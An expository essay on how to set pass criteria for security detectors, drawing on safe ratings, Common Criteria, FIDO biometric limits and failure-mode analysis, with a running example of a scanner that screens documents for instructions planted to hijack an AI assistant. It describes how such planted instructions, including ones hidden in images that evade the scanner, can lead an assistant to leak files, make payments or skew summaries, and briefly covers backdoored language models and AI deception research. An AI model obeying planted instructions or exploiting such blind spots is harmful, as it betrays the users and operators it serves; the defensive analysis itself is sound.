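The authorising official can accept a risk on behalf of the organisation, but many of the people a miss would harm don't know the scanner exists. In the 2008 edition of *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson writes that evaluation is necessary and hard because one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure.

Anderson thinks a rational PC user would accept some misses and want only medium assurance, because high assurance is expensive and "we can live with the odd virus". But he argues that the market provides less than that. Companies competing to dominate a platform ship too little security because it gets in the way of the software developers they need to attract. Their customers also want less security than would be best for society, because much of the damage done by an insecure computer on the internet falls on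 other people. Both groups may compare their own costs correctly while leaving out the costs to others.

If the company is worth $50 million, it can lose no more than that in the $200 million disaster, and its creditors and victims bear the rest. The average miss then costs the company about $55,000, so A is the cheaper scanner for it. When everyone's losses are counted, the average is $205,000 and B is cheaper. Better estimates of the attack rate or the miss rate would not correct the company's choice.

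Misplaced incentives can also make a detector too strict. A security team that is blamed for every miss but doesn't pay for the time false alarms waste has a reason to choose B even when a miss costs $5,000. Anderson makes a related complaint that platform companies often design their security measures to push costs onto users.

The official has to consider harm to outsiders, but that isn't the same as getting their agreement, and the official still works for the organisation that saves the money. NIST recognises that people with a stake in an asset may value it differently and says that such conflicts must be resolved. FedRAMP goes a little further by requiring providers to report their weaknesses and letting each agency decide whether to keep using the service, but the citizens whose records the agency holds still have no say.

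Governments can set a minimum that everyone must meet, or make companies pay for the harm they cause to others. US policy on software has recently moved away from a common minimum. Wiley Rein's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate In Favor Of A Risk-Based Approach* (2026) reports that the White House budget office withdrew a rule requiring agencies to obtain a standard declaration of secure development practices from software producers. Each agency now sets a policy that matches its own assessment of risk. This is sensible if the agency would suffer most of the harm from a break-in, since it knows its own systems best, but it is harder to defend if the break-in could spread to other agencies.

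### Misses that nobody notices

Checking a false alarm reveals the error, but a miss looks exactly like a harmless document that the scanner correctly passed. The company will learn about a fraudulent payment when the real supplier complains, but it may never learn that a planted instruction led the assistant to leave a competitor out of a comparison. The known misses are therefore an incomplete and probably unrepresentative sample, and an estimate of harm based on them can be badly wrong.

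Anderson describes a way to estimate how many software bugs remain undiscovered. Someone adds 100 errors to a program, and testers find 70 of them along with 70 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, about 30 genuine errors remain. The company could plant harmless imitation attacks that it knows the scanner misses, and count how many its staff discover by other means. Anderson warns that more errors almost always remain than this method estimates, because undiscovered errors tend to be harder to find than planted ones. The same is probably true of real attacks, because attackers want them to stay hidden.

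FedRAMP requires providers to treat a failure in their process for finding and handling weaknesses as a weakness itself. For the scanner, this means investigating both why it passed the document and why nobody noticed the miss for six months. Fixing these failures protects against later attacks, so it supports accepting misses only if the company can withstand the harm done before it notices, and a single irreversible disaster may leave nothing to repair.

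### Attack rates that nobody knows

All these figures assume 10 attacks a day, an estimate few companies could justify, but choosing between A and B may not require an accurate one. B's false alarms cost $49,000 a day more than A's. If each miss costs $5,000, B has to stop about ten more attacks a day than A to make up the difference. At the measured miss rates, that would take about 245 attacks a day, so a company that is unsure whether it receives 2 attacks a day or 100 can still choose A with confidence.

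Attackers also respond to the defence. If they learn what gets past A, its miss rate will rise, and if their attacks succeed more often, they may send more of them. At 10 attacks a day, A would cost only $51,000 even if it missed everything, barely more than B. But if attackers sent 100 a day and half got past A, its cost would rise to $251,000. B would cost $55,000 if it still missed only 1%, although attackers could study B as well. A strong scanner might also discourage attackers, which would make it worth more than calculated here, unless they moved on to a neighbour with a weaker one.

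The company can monitor attacks and repeat the calculation when conditions change, but the results will always lag behind the attackers. NIST notes that nobody can know every form of attack or accident in advance, and recommends focusing on the effects to be controlled rather than their causes. Limits on harm are therefore more dependable than forecasts of how often attackers will try. A buyer who can't predict the number of attacks may still be able to judge how much time, skill and equipment an attack would take, and can require the detector to withstand attackers up to that level.

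## How certification schemes define resistance to a stated attacker

Certification schemes usually describe a particular attacker and test whether a product resists that attacker, rather than every possible attack. The description may be a list of tools and a time limit, a score for the attacker's effort, or a set of fake fingers and faces. Safes are a useful first example, although they are not detectors. Blaze (2004) argues in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* that the safe trade defines its attackers far more precisely than computer security does, perhaps because of its long experience.

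### Minutes of resistance

The American testing company UL publishes a standard for burglary-resistant safes, UL 687. Its current edition, UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), sorts safes into classes named after the attacker's equipment and the minutes of resistance. TL-15 and TL-30 safes resist tools for 15 and 30 minutes respectively. The TRTL classes add cutting torches, and TXTL-60X6, listed in UL (2009), adds explosives. Testers attack only the door and front face of a plain TL-15 safe, but they also attack the body if the class ends in X6.

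In the TL-15 test, the attackers use common mechanical and electrical hand tools. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a retailer's guide, they succeed if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. Another retailer, Safe and Vault Store, explains that the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a burglary can take much longer than the 15 minutes on the label.

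Schemes can also vary the number of attackers and what counts as success. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* summarises the three levels in UL's separate standard for gun safes. The lowest level is a five-minute attack by one technician with common hand tools. The middle level has two technicians, ten minutes and more aggressive tools. The top level also lasts ten minutes, but it allows the most advanced tools and limits the hole to two square inches.

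The best UL classes that Blaze lists are rated to resist attack for 15, 30 or 60 minutes, and the US government rates its own containers at either ten minutes or zero against forced entry. These times assume testers with good equipment and laboratory conditions. Blaze notes that even a zero-minute container may take an hour or longer to open in the field, and that the attempt would attract considerable attention. But somebody may invent a better tool after the test, so the rating isn't a guaranteed minimum. Blaze treats the ratings as guidelines for comparing safes.

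A rating also covers only one way in. A TL-15 safe may have a UL Group 2 lock, which offers only moderate resistance to an expert who attacks the lock instead of the door. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2016) reports that a researcher recovered the codes of electronic safe locks that UL rated as high-security, an attack that the steel in the door did nothing to prevent. A buyer needs a rating for each route an attacker might take, and the lowest one matters most.

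### When delay is enough

If a burglar can open any safe eventually, a safe is useful only when somebody arrives first. Suppose that the burglar starts work at time zero and needs P minutes to get in. An alarm goes off after D minutes, and guards arrive R minutes later. They arrive in time if

P > D + R

Protection must last longer than detection and response combined. If a vibration sensor goes off after 2 minutes and guards take another 10 to arrive, the total is 12 minutes, so a safe that lasts 15 minutes is good enough. If the police respond instead and take 20 minutes, the total is 22 minutes, so that safe is inadequate but one that lasts 30 minutes is enough.

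Subtracting D from both sides gives P − D > R, so only the delay after the alarm counts. If the sensor reacts only when the door opens, D equals P, so P − D is zero and no safe is strong enough. A thicker door would keep the burglar working longer, but it would delay the alarm by the same amount.

The rule treats all three times as fixed, but they vary. Suppose the guards take more than 13 minutes on one night in ten, and the sensor misses 5% of attacks. With the 15-minute safe, the guards arrive in time in about 86% of burglaries (0.9 × 0.95). About one in seven burglaries succeeds, even though the safe performs as rated.

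The rule also assumes that the attack takes time and that someone can stop it. A company can create that time by holding the AI assistant's first payment to any new supplier for a day, provided someone checks it within that day.

### Scoring the attacker's effort

Minutes are a poor measure of attacks on software, because an attacker may spend months preparing an attack that takes a second. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, therefore count several kinds of effort. A laboratory evaluates the product and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificates, according to *SoK*, a former evaluator's study of how such evaluations fail (Patel, 2026).

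*CEM:2022*, the Common Criteria evaluators' manual, scores attack potential on five factors. The table applies them to an invented attack on the document scanner. The attack takes an expert three weeks and requires a few hours of access to the scanner, specialised equipment, and design information that the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement.

| Factor | Range of points | Invented attack | Points |
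|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Easy, under a day | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (multiple bespoke) | Specialised | 4 |
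| Total | | | 18 |

A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The invented attack is Moderate.

Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the first two, the product must resist attackers with Basic potential. Level 3 raises this to Enhanced-Basic, level 4 to Moderate and level 5 to High. A product fails if even one attack within the chosen level's potential succeeds. A scanner whose easiest successful attack requires Moderate potential could therefore pass at level 3 but not at level 4.

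Evaluators also search more thoroughly for weaknesses at the higher levels. At level 1 they search public sources for known weaknesses. At level 3 they also read the research literature and follow up anything in the developer's documents that worries them, and at levels 4 and 5 they work through all of those documents using a method agreed in advance. They then attack the product themselves and write up each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it.

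The scores are less exact than they look. In the manual's worked example, a layman could guess a numeric code in about 42 hours with standard equipment and easy access. The manual gives this attack 1 point and rates it below Basic. But by the manual's table, the attack scores 2 (1 for the time and 1 for the access), and anything from 0 to 9 is Basic. The product fails at every level either way, but a similar error near a boundary could change the result. If the attack on the scanner needed two days of access instead of a few hours, it would score 4 for opportunity instead of 1. The total would rise to 21, which is High, and this attack would no longer stop the scanner from passing at level 4.

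Common Criteria states that the values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The manual also warns that weaknesses that each seem hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together.

Scores also change over time. If somebody published a free tool that let a layman carry out the attack on the scanner in an afternoon, only the point for access would remain, and the total would fall from 18 to 1. The unchanged scanner would then fail at every level. An AI model that could do the expert's work would have a similar effect.

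### Weaknesses that a product may keep

A product can pass even if the evaluators know how to break it. If an attack requires more effort than the chosen level covers, the evaluators report the weakness it exploits as a residual vulnerability but don't fail the product for it. In a level 3 evaluation, the weakness behind the invented attack on the scanner would be a residual vulnerability. The report must describe the weakness, name the requirement it violates and give its score on each factor.

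The list is incomplete because evaluators don't have to look for weaknesses above the chosen level. They report those they happen to find, but the Swedish certification body, CSEC, requires them to report only residual vulnerabilities one category above the level (*Scheme Note 22*, 2022). At level 2, the attack on the scanner could go unreported because it is two categories above Basic. In the same note, CSEC tells evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass before the final report.

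Evaluators may also discount a weakness because of the product's surroundings. If patrols would catch an intruder before an attack could finish, the evaluators can treat the attack as infeasible, which is reasonable for a buyer who has patrols.

A buyer accepts residual risk much as an authorising official does, but may not know what the risks are. The evaluators list residual vulnerabilities in their technical report, which, as Patel points out, is not published. The public gets a shorter certification report and the security target, the document in which the developer states what the product is supposed to do.

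### A limit for every kind of spoof

Face and fingerprint readers have to detect spoofs, such as masks and artificial fingers, so they are a closer comparison to the document scanner than a safe is. The international standard for testing them, ISO/IEC 30107-3, specifies which error rates a laboratory must report, but the limits on those rates can come from elsewhere. For example, *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, from the test laboratory iBeta, describes how iBeta defined its own levels and performance requirements. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022*, staff in its Level 2 test used five types of spoof with up to $300 of material for each, and no more than 1% could succeed. A buyer therefore learns little from "Tested to ISO 30107-3" without knowing the laboratory's level and limit.

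The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in without passwords, limits the share of each type of spoof that a biometric reader may accept. Under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a laboratory tests the reader with 14 types of spoof and 15 test subjects. At the lower certification levels, BioLevels 1 and 1+, the reader may accept at most 15% of the spoofs of any one type. At BioLevels 2 and 2+, the limit is 7%. Systems that compare a selfie with an identity document may accept at most 7% of the spoofs of any one type and must accept less than 4% across all types together.

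An average miss rate can hide a type of spoof that always works. Suppose a reader stops 13 types every time and never stops the fourteenth. If the laboratory tries each type equally often, the average miss rate is 1/14, or about 7.1%, which is well within a 15% limit on the average. That is the success rate of an attacker who picks types at random. An attacker who knows about the fourteenth type will use only that one and get in every time, so resistance to this attacker has to be measured by the miss rate for the worst type.

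A selfie system that accepted 6% of attacks of every type would meet each separate limit but fail the overall limit of 4%.

An earlier FIDO draft, from January 2018, was more lenient. It allowed one type at each of its two difficulty levels to exceed 20%, as long as no type reached 50%.

The developer chooses the reader's threshold but must keep it the same for every test. Otherwise, the developer could use a strict threshold against spoofs and a lax one for genuine users. At BioLevel 2+, the reader must use that threshold to reject genuine users less than 5% of the time and accept strangers less than 0.01% of the time. The limit for spoofs is 700 times higher than the limit for strangers, because the strangers in the test simply present their own face or finger. The FIDO Alliance warns that the low rate for strangers does not measure resistance to a deliberate attack.

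A reader that passes certification can still give a persistent attacker a good chance of getting in. FIDO allows a selfie system to give each person up to five tries. If a spoof succeeded 7% of the time and the tries were independent, the attacker's chance of getting in would be 1 − 0.93^5, or about 30%. The real figure should be lower, because a spoof that fails once will probably fail again.

FIDO biometric certification is harder to pass than its limits suggest. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a certified fingerprint reader accepted fewer than 1% of spoofs in 2,100 tries. If those tries were spread evenly over 14 types of spoof, each type would get 150, and a 7% limit would allow ten successes per type. A reader with a true miss rate of 5% for every type would have an 87% chance of staying within that limit on any one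 type, but only about a one in seven chance of doing so on all 14. The FIDO requirements therefore assume that developers will aim well below the limit.

Some attacks fall outside these limits, such as bypassing the camera and feeding the system false video directly. FIDO requires only that the developer document its protections against this and that the laboratory check the documentation. A selfie system could earn a certificate with a measured spoof rate of zero without anyone having tested it against such video.

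### Airport scanners and secret thresholds

Governments set minimum detection rates and maximum false-alarm rates for airport explosives scanners, but they keep the important details secret because someone who knew the smallest amount of explosive a scanner must detect could bring slightly less. Knowing that a safe is rated TL-15 is less useful to a burglar, who still has to spend 15 minutes on the safe.

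Secrecy prevents passengers and independent researchers from checking whether the requirement is strict enough or whether the scanners meet it. Covert tests provide some evidence. Inspectors carry imitation threats through a working checkpoint without warning the staff, which tests the scanner, the people and the procedures together.

A checkpoint can perform much worse than its scanner does in the laboratory. The cargo scanner in Cazares's example detects 90% of threats, but most of its alarms are false. If tired operators waved through one alarm in five without looking, the checkpoint would stop only 72% of threats, even though the scanner would still score 90% in a laboratory test. An airport therefore needs separate pass criteria for the scanner and the checkpoint.

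### Certified products that failed

Some certified products have failed. Patel describes a certified PIN-entry device, the kind of terminal where shoppers type their card's PIN, that researchers defeated with everyday objects. In 2017, other researchers described ROCA, a flaw in how certain chips generated cryptographic keys that made it practical to work out the secret key from the public one. Some of these chips had certificates at high assurance levels.

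In 2009, eight years before the ROCA paper, the security economists Anderson and Fuloria warned that certification can become security theatre, which reassures people without protecting them. They argued that because the developer chooses and pays the laboratory, a laboratory known for finding problems may lose customers.

Patel replies that people read far too much into a certificate. It covers one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements listed in the security target. It doesn't show that the product has no weaknesses, and it doesn't cover any feature the developer left outside the evaluation boundary, even if that is the feature customers use most.

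The attacker assumed in an evaluation may also be weaker than buyers imagine. Evaluations against the standard requirements for a product type, as in the US scheme, assume an attacker with only Basic attack potential. Patel observes that certified products tend to attract much more capable attackers.

A certificate covers only a specific version and configuration of a product, which causes problems once the product is in use. When the developer releases a security update, the customer can either install it and run an uncertified version or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Many administrators never use the certified configuration, because its instructions are in a separate document that they don't know exists.

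A FIDO certificate can be specific about what the laboratory tested. One entry in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists version 9.0.3 of a face-verification product, the version of the requirements, the laboratory, an expiry date in January 2028 and the measured error rates, including 0.00% for spoofs. It doesn't list which types of spoof the laboratory used or how many times it tried them.

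### Does a narrow claim answer the charge?

The limited scope of a certificate explains some failures of certified products. If a product fails because of a later update or a feature that nobody evaluated, the failure isn't evidence that the evaluation was a sham, because the certificate didn't cover that update or feature.

The PIN-entry device is a different case, because even the lowest level of analysis should catch a cheap attack that uses everyday objects. Patel explains that nobody had thought of anything so simple, and that no one can write a procedure for finding an unknown flaw. That may be true, but the evaluation still failed at its own narrow task, and reading the certificate more carefully would not have helped the shops that bought the device.

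ROCA is harder to judge. The evaluators had claimed that these chips resisted High attack potential, so a narrow claim is not an obvious excuse. Yet under the official scoring, an attack that takes an expert more than six months to find and develop scores 25 on time and expertise alone, which is Beyond High. If ROCA took that long, its discovery was outside the resistance claimed in the certificates. This defence is correct under the rules but not much comfort to a buyer, because once the discoverers publish such an attack, other people can use it without repeating the research, while the certificate stays the same.

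Patel doesn't think the wording settles the matter either. The evaluators know which parts they tested thoroughly and which they barely touched, but the certificate reduces this to one word, "certified". Government buyers often need that certification before they can buy a product. A narrow, honest claim can still mislead the people who act on it, and the incentives that Anderson and Fuloria describe would remain even if everyone read the small print.

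Even so, Patel argues that the search for known weaknesses reliably catches old flaws that a product has inherited from its components, as long as the developer lists those components honestly. Showing that certification as a whole is worthless would require comparing how often certified products and similar uncertified ones fail. A few famous failures can't provide that comparison, and Patel makes no claims about how common each kind of failure is. The study also draws on one evaluator's experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and vulnerability analysis is the part furthest from that experience.

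The criticism applies more to how people use certificates than to the tests themselves, except in the case of the PIN-entry device. The remedy is therefore to publish more of what the evaluators know. Patel suggests a machine-readable certificate that could state the exact configuration, how thorough the testing was and how far the search for weaknesses went, but doubts that buyers would read it.

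Patel considers it unclear what a certificate for a machine-learning detector should state, because nobody can list the model's behaviours and check each one. FIDO's approach partly addresses this problem, since a laboratory can test a detector without understanding how it works. A certificate for the document scanner could name 14 types of planted instruction, fix the threshold, and limit the misses for each type and the false alarms on ordinary documents. It would not cover other types, so the developer would need to tell the buyer separately about any it already knew could get through.

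## Known failure modes and what documenting them must include

A known failure mode is a described condition under which people should expect a detector to miss attacks or raise false alarms. Suppose the document scanner's developer knows that the scanner ignores words inside images. The scanner will miss almost every instruction that appears only in an image.

A single miss, such as a planted instruction that got past the detector, becomes evidence of a failure mode when somebody works out why it got through and which other documents would get through for the same reason. Many failure modes are vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, but a scanner that flags most security newsletters has a failure mode even if nobody is attacking it.

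A description of a failure mode is specific enough if two people who read it would agree on which new documents the scanner is likely to get wrong. "Performs less well on unusual documents" doesn't meet that test. A general disclaimer such as "no scanner catches everything" doesn't meet it either, because it applies to every detector and doesn't help anyone predict when this one will fail. An unknown weakness, meaning one that nobody has described yet, can do just as much harm, but nobody can plan for it individually.

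### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to find failure modes before they cause harm. The international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software and human procedures. Analysts divide a system into parts, state what each part should do, and list the ways it could fail. For each failure mode, they record its causes, its effects, the existing controls and any way to detect it. They then rank the failure modes and decide what to do about them.

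NASA's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024) separates the failure mode, which is what an observer would see, from its causes and from its effects at three levels. In the scanner example, the failure mode is that the scanner passes a document with an instruction in an image. The cause is that the scanner receives only the extracted text. The local effect is a wrong verdict, the effect at the next level is that the assistant reads the instruction, and the ultimate effect might be that the assistant emails a confidential file to a stranger. Separating causes from effects helps because their remedies differ. The developer could remove the cause by adding text recognition, while the operator could prevent the ultimate effect by not letting the assistant email strangers.

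NASA rates each failure mode from 1 to 5 for likelihood, for severity, and for how hard it is for people or systems to detect, prevent or mitigate. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number of up to 125. A company might rate the image failure 5 for likelihood, 4 for severity, and 5 for detection and prevention because nothing would reveal or stop it, which gives a risk priority number of 100. A control that would probably catch the failure in time could lower the last rating to 2 and the risk priority number to 40.

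These numbers help sort a long list, but they make a poor pass criterion. A rare catastrophe that nobody would notice scores 25 (1 × 5 × 5), the same as a frequent catastrophe that somebody would certainly catch (5 × 5 × 1). NASA also keeps a separate list of items whose failure would be critical. Each item needs a control plan and a "retention rationale", which explains why the engineers are keeping it even though it can fail in this way.

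Some of NASA's ground rules don't suit security. Under them, analysts assume that only one failure happens at a time, and they leave out sabotage and misuse. But an attacker can combine failures and cause conditions that would almost never occur by chance. For example, if a detector misses words in images, such words may be rare in ordinary documents but appear in every attack once attackers know about the failure. Analysts should therefore rate the likelihood of a detector's failures on the assumption that attackers know about them.

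### Known and unknown hazards on the road

The scanner that ignores images works as its developer designed it, but the design isn't good enough for the job. Carmakers have the same problem with systems that use cameras and software to recognise their surroundings. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise in such systems without any fault, and ISO considers it particularly relevant to machine learning. A triggering condition is the circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour, such as low sun shining into a camera.

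Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazards. They search for unknown hazards to make them known, and can then change the design or restrict where the system operates until the known hazards no longer cause dangerous behaviour. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) cautions against measuring progress only by the number of hazardous scenarios left, because risk also depends on how often each one occurs and how much harm it does.

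Developers assess known hazards one by one, but they need statistics for the unknown ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through ISO's example of an automatic emergency brake. A false alarm makes the car brake for no reason, and the car behind may hit it. In the example, such braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Suppose people cause one such collision per million kilometres. If false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate, about three million kilometres without one would give 95% confidence that the brake meets the criterion. This test covers triggering conditions that nobody has thought of, because the cars encounter whatever happens on the road.

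Such testing is expensive. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing it and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios remain or how likely they are.

The statistical argument is much weaker for a security detector. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from the standard and covers attacks on vehicles in a different one, ISO/SAE 21434. Low sun makes a camera fail by chance, whereas an attacker may spend a month looking for a document that gets past the scanner. Three million ordinary documents without an incident are therefore poor evidence about the next deliberate attack. Separating known from unknown failures is still useful, and so is ISO's requirement to keep monitoring a system in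 use, including checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

### Signalled and silent failures

The image failure is dangerous partly because the scanner returns an ordinary "harmless" verdict. If it reported that it couldn't read part of the document, other software could hold the document back. A failure is signalled if the detector gives some sign that it hasn't done its job, such as an error message or malformed output, and silent if the verdict looks like any other.

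*Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a detector is damaged. It examined malware detectors built into computer chips, which judge a running program from counts of low-level events in the processor. The researchers simulated single faults, such as one flipped bit in a stored number, in 140 versions of these detectors and compared each damaged detector's error rates with those of the intact one.

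Some faults produced a malformed output, which a simple check could catch. Others left the output looking normal but lowered the detection rate by at least five percentage points. The team called a fault "silent" only if it changed both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the versions that completed testing, an average of 70% of faults in detectors based on decision trees were silent, and 5.7% seriously reduced detection. For detectors that mostly rely on weighted sums, the figures were 31% and 14%.

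The faults behind the 70% figure hardly changed the overall error rates, although they could still change which malware a detector caught. The faults that reduced detection matter more. In one decision tree, a single fault cut the detection rate from 97% to 37%, and the damaged detector still returned well-formed verdicts.

An operator can notice such a fall only by comparing verdicts with the right answers, which nobody has for live traffic. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a change of 0.1 points would take more than 70,000 labelled samples. By the same formula, roughly 100 known attacks would usually reveal a five-point fall from 97%. The scanner's operator could run that many through it every week to check whether it had deteriorated, but this would reveal the image failure only if some of the attacks were in images.

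The team argues that a security detector doesn't always need to repair its own faults, because if it can detect them, the computer can fall back on scanning with software. They estimate that detecting a fault takes about 1.15 times the chip area of the protected part and correcting one takes about 2.3 times, but they haven't tested this on physical chips.

### One entry for the document scanner

A useful entry gives the triggering condition, the evidence and measured failure rate, whether anyone would notice the failure, the compensating control, the person responsible and a review date. A compensating control is another measure that limits the harm when the detector fails in a known way. Here is an entry for the image failure, with invented figures.

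| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The instruction appears only as words inside an image. Version 4.2 of the scanner reads only text, but the assistant also reads images. |
| Evidence and measured rate | In November 2026, testers put 300 instructions into images, and the scanner missed 297 (99%). It missed 3 of the same instructions as plain text (1%). About 40,000 of the million documents a day contain images with words. |
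| Would anyone notice? | Not from the verdict, which looks normal. Separate software can find images that contain words. |
| Compensating control | That software removes these images before the assistant reads the document. If a user restores them, the assistant can't send email or make payments in that session. In tests with restored images, none of the 300 instructions led to an email or payment. |
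| Remaining harm | The assistant may give the user a misleading summary of a document with restored images. |
| Person responsible | The head of email security, by name |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the scanner changes, the assistant gains a new tool or an attack of this kind succeeds |

The entry needs a separate miss rate for the triggering condition, as with FIDO's types of spoof, because an overall rate can hide the failure. The number of harmless documents that meet the condition also matters, because it determines how disruptive a control would be. Blocking 40,000 harmless documents a day would probably be intolerable, but removing their images might be acceptable.

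The person responsible needs the authority to restrict the assistant, or they can do little when the review date arrives. NASA updates its analysis after design changes, test results and failures in use. The review date matters most for failures that nobody intends to fix, which NIST lets organisations leave out of their plans of action.

### How developers and researchers describe limits

When Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models in February 2026, it also listed the scanner's known limitations. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that an attacker chose during training. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has more difficulty with varied responses such as insecure code. It may also miss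 triggers meant to identify a model. Microsoft tested it only on language models.

These specific conditions are much more useful than a disclaimer, but the announcement doesn't give a miss rate for any of them or separate failures that users would notice from silent ones. Someone without the model's files can't run the scanner and so knows that the model hasn't been checked, but someone who scans a model with a backdoor for writing insecure code may find nothing and conclude that it is safe. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence, but doesn't identify which other part would catch the backdoors it misses. These omissions are understandable in a research announcement, but a company that relies on the scanner would have to find the missing information itself.

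Researchers don't agree that every paper must document failures. In February 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, brought together about 25 researchers to discuss how to detect deception by AI models. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) lists five things the participants thought researchers must report: how they know when a model is lying, what their method is supposed to detect, what assumptions it depends on, which inputs they tested, and how well it works on other kinds of input. Of the 17 participants who voted, 6 considered reporting known failure cases essential and 10 considered it nice to have. Participants noted that deliberately attacking a method takes resources that not every research project has.

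They also agreed that safety claims about a deployed model must meet a higher standard than a paper that explores a new technique, so the vote is a weak argument against requiring failure modes in a pass criterion. Much of an entry would follow from the points they did consider essential. For example, if a method assumes that a model writes out its reasoning, its developers already know that one triggering condition is a model that doesn't.

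An entry should also show how easily an attacker can bring about the condition. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the US non-profit MITRE, has a scheme for rating this. Its *Components of a Robust Detection* compares two ways to detect intruders who schedule malicious tasks on a Windows computer. One looks for the digital fingerprint of a known tool. It raises very few false alarms but matches only that exact file. The other looks for a change in the computer's settings that occurs whenever anyone schedules a task. It misses far less but also flags ordinary software updates.

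The scheme gives a higher rating to detections that an attacker can avoid only by switching to a different technique. For the settings check, that rating depends on the claim that every way of scheduling a task leaves the same trace. The entry should record this claim as an assumption, since somebody may find an exception.

Sometimes the documentation is incomplete because nobody has looked hard enough for flaws. Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*, tested nine tools that search software for insecure uses of cryptography, such as an obsolete cipher, and found 19 undocumented flaws. They distinguished misuses outside a tool's stated scope from those within it that the tool missed even in their simplest form. A false claim about scope stops buyers from planning around a limit, as they could if it were declared. One tool, CogniCrypt, didn't flag some code that it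 couldn't analyse or tell the user to check it by hand. Its developers agreed that it should, which would let users know when the analysis had failed.

### When a documented failure should block a pass

Documenting a failure doesn't make it less dangerous. If no other control covers the image failure, the scanner provides almost no protection against anyone who knows about it, and the company shouldn't pass the scanner for documents with images. The company could pass it for documents without images if software enforces that restriction, because the restriction then serves as the control. It could also accept the failure if the possible harm is small enough, for instance because the assistant only summarises public web pages.

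The plan for controlling a detector's failures matters more than the reason for keeping the detector. NASA's examples of retention rationales include a lack of alternatives, but that doesn't protect anyone when an item fails. The company also needs evidence that the control works on the attacks the detector misses, since both could fail on the same ones.

A developer could document so many failure modes that almost any miss would be excused. Suppose a criterion allows 5% misses "except under documented failure modes", and 30% of attacks meet a documented condition. A scanner that misses 99% of those attacks and 1% of the rest would pass, even though it misses about 30% of all attacks (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 99%). The buyer can prevent this by applying the 5% limit to all attacks and counting an attack as stopped only if the scanner or a compensating control stops it. Limiting the number of documented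 failure modes would be a worse rule, because a developer could comply by searching less for failures or by merging ten specific ones into a vague one.

### Publishing failures or keeping them secret

A precise list of failures is also useful to attackers. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same principle, the company should judge the scanner as if attackers had read the list, though the principle doesn't require the company to publish it.

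The comparison with ciphers is also imperfect. Someone who loses a key can quickly replace it and be secure again, but retraining a scanner takes time and may not remove the failure. Keeping a failure secret can therefore give a developer time to fix it, although attackers may find it anyway, since anyone who can send documents to the company can test images on the scanner.

Secrecy also has a downside for users. Ami and colleagues reported the flaws they found to the tools' developers, and CryptoGuard's developers accepted a fix. But the researchers withheld the name of another tool because its developers asked them to. More than 3,000 open-source projects use that tool, and their maintainers couldn't tell from the paper that its flaws affected them. However, some participants in FAR.AI's workshop saw reasons not to make every failure case public.

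A reasonable compromise is for the developer to publish the condition in general terms, without working examples, and give the full entry to the people who have to act on it, such as the buyer, the testing laboratory and the operators of the compensating control. If the developer announces that the scanner doesn't read images, users learn to be careful with images, and attackers learn little they couldn't have found out in a few attempts. The developer should restrict the exact wording of an instruction that gets through until there is a fix or a control. The company should also ask whether it would still pass the scanner if the full list of failure modes leaked. If it wouldn't, the scanner passed only because of a secret that the company may not be able to keep.

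### What a search for failures must include

A short list of failures can mean that a detector is good or that nobody searched properly, so the record has to describe the search as well as its results.

Testers should start from a broad collection of known attacks and vary each one. Ami and colleagues collected 105 kinds of cryptographic misuse from 20 years of academic and industry sources and generated 20,303 test cases from them. They counted 76 instances in which a particular tool had a particular flaw. In 45 of these (59%), the tool handled the basic example but failed on a variant, so testing only basic examples would have missed most of the problems. The team acknowledged that its collection might be incomplete and that its method can't guarantee finding every flaw.

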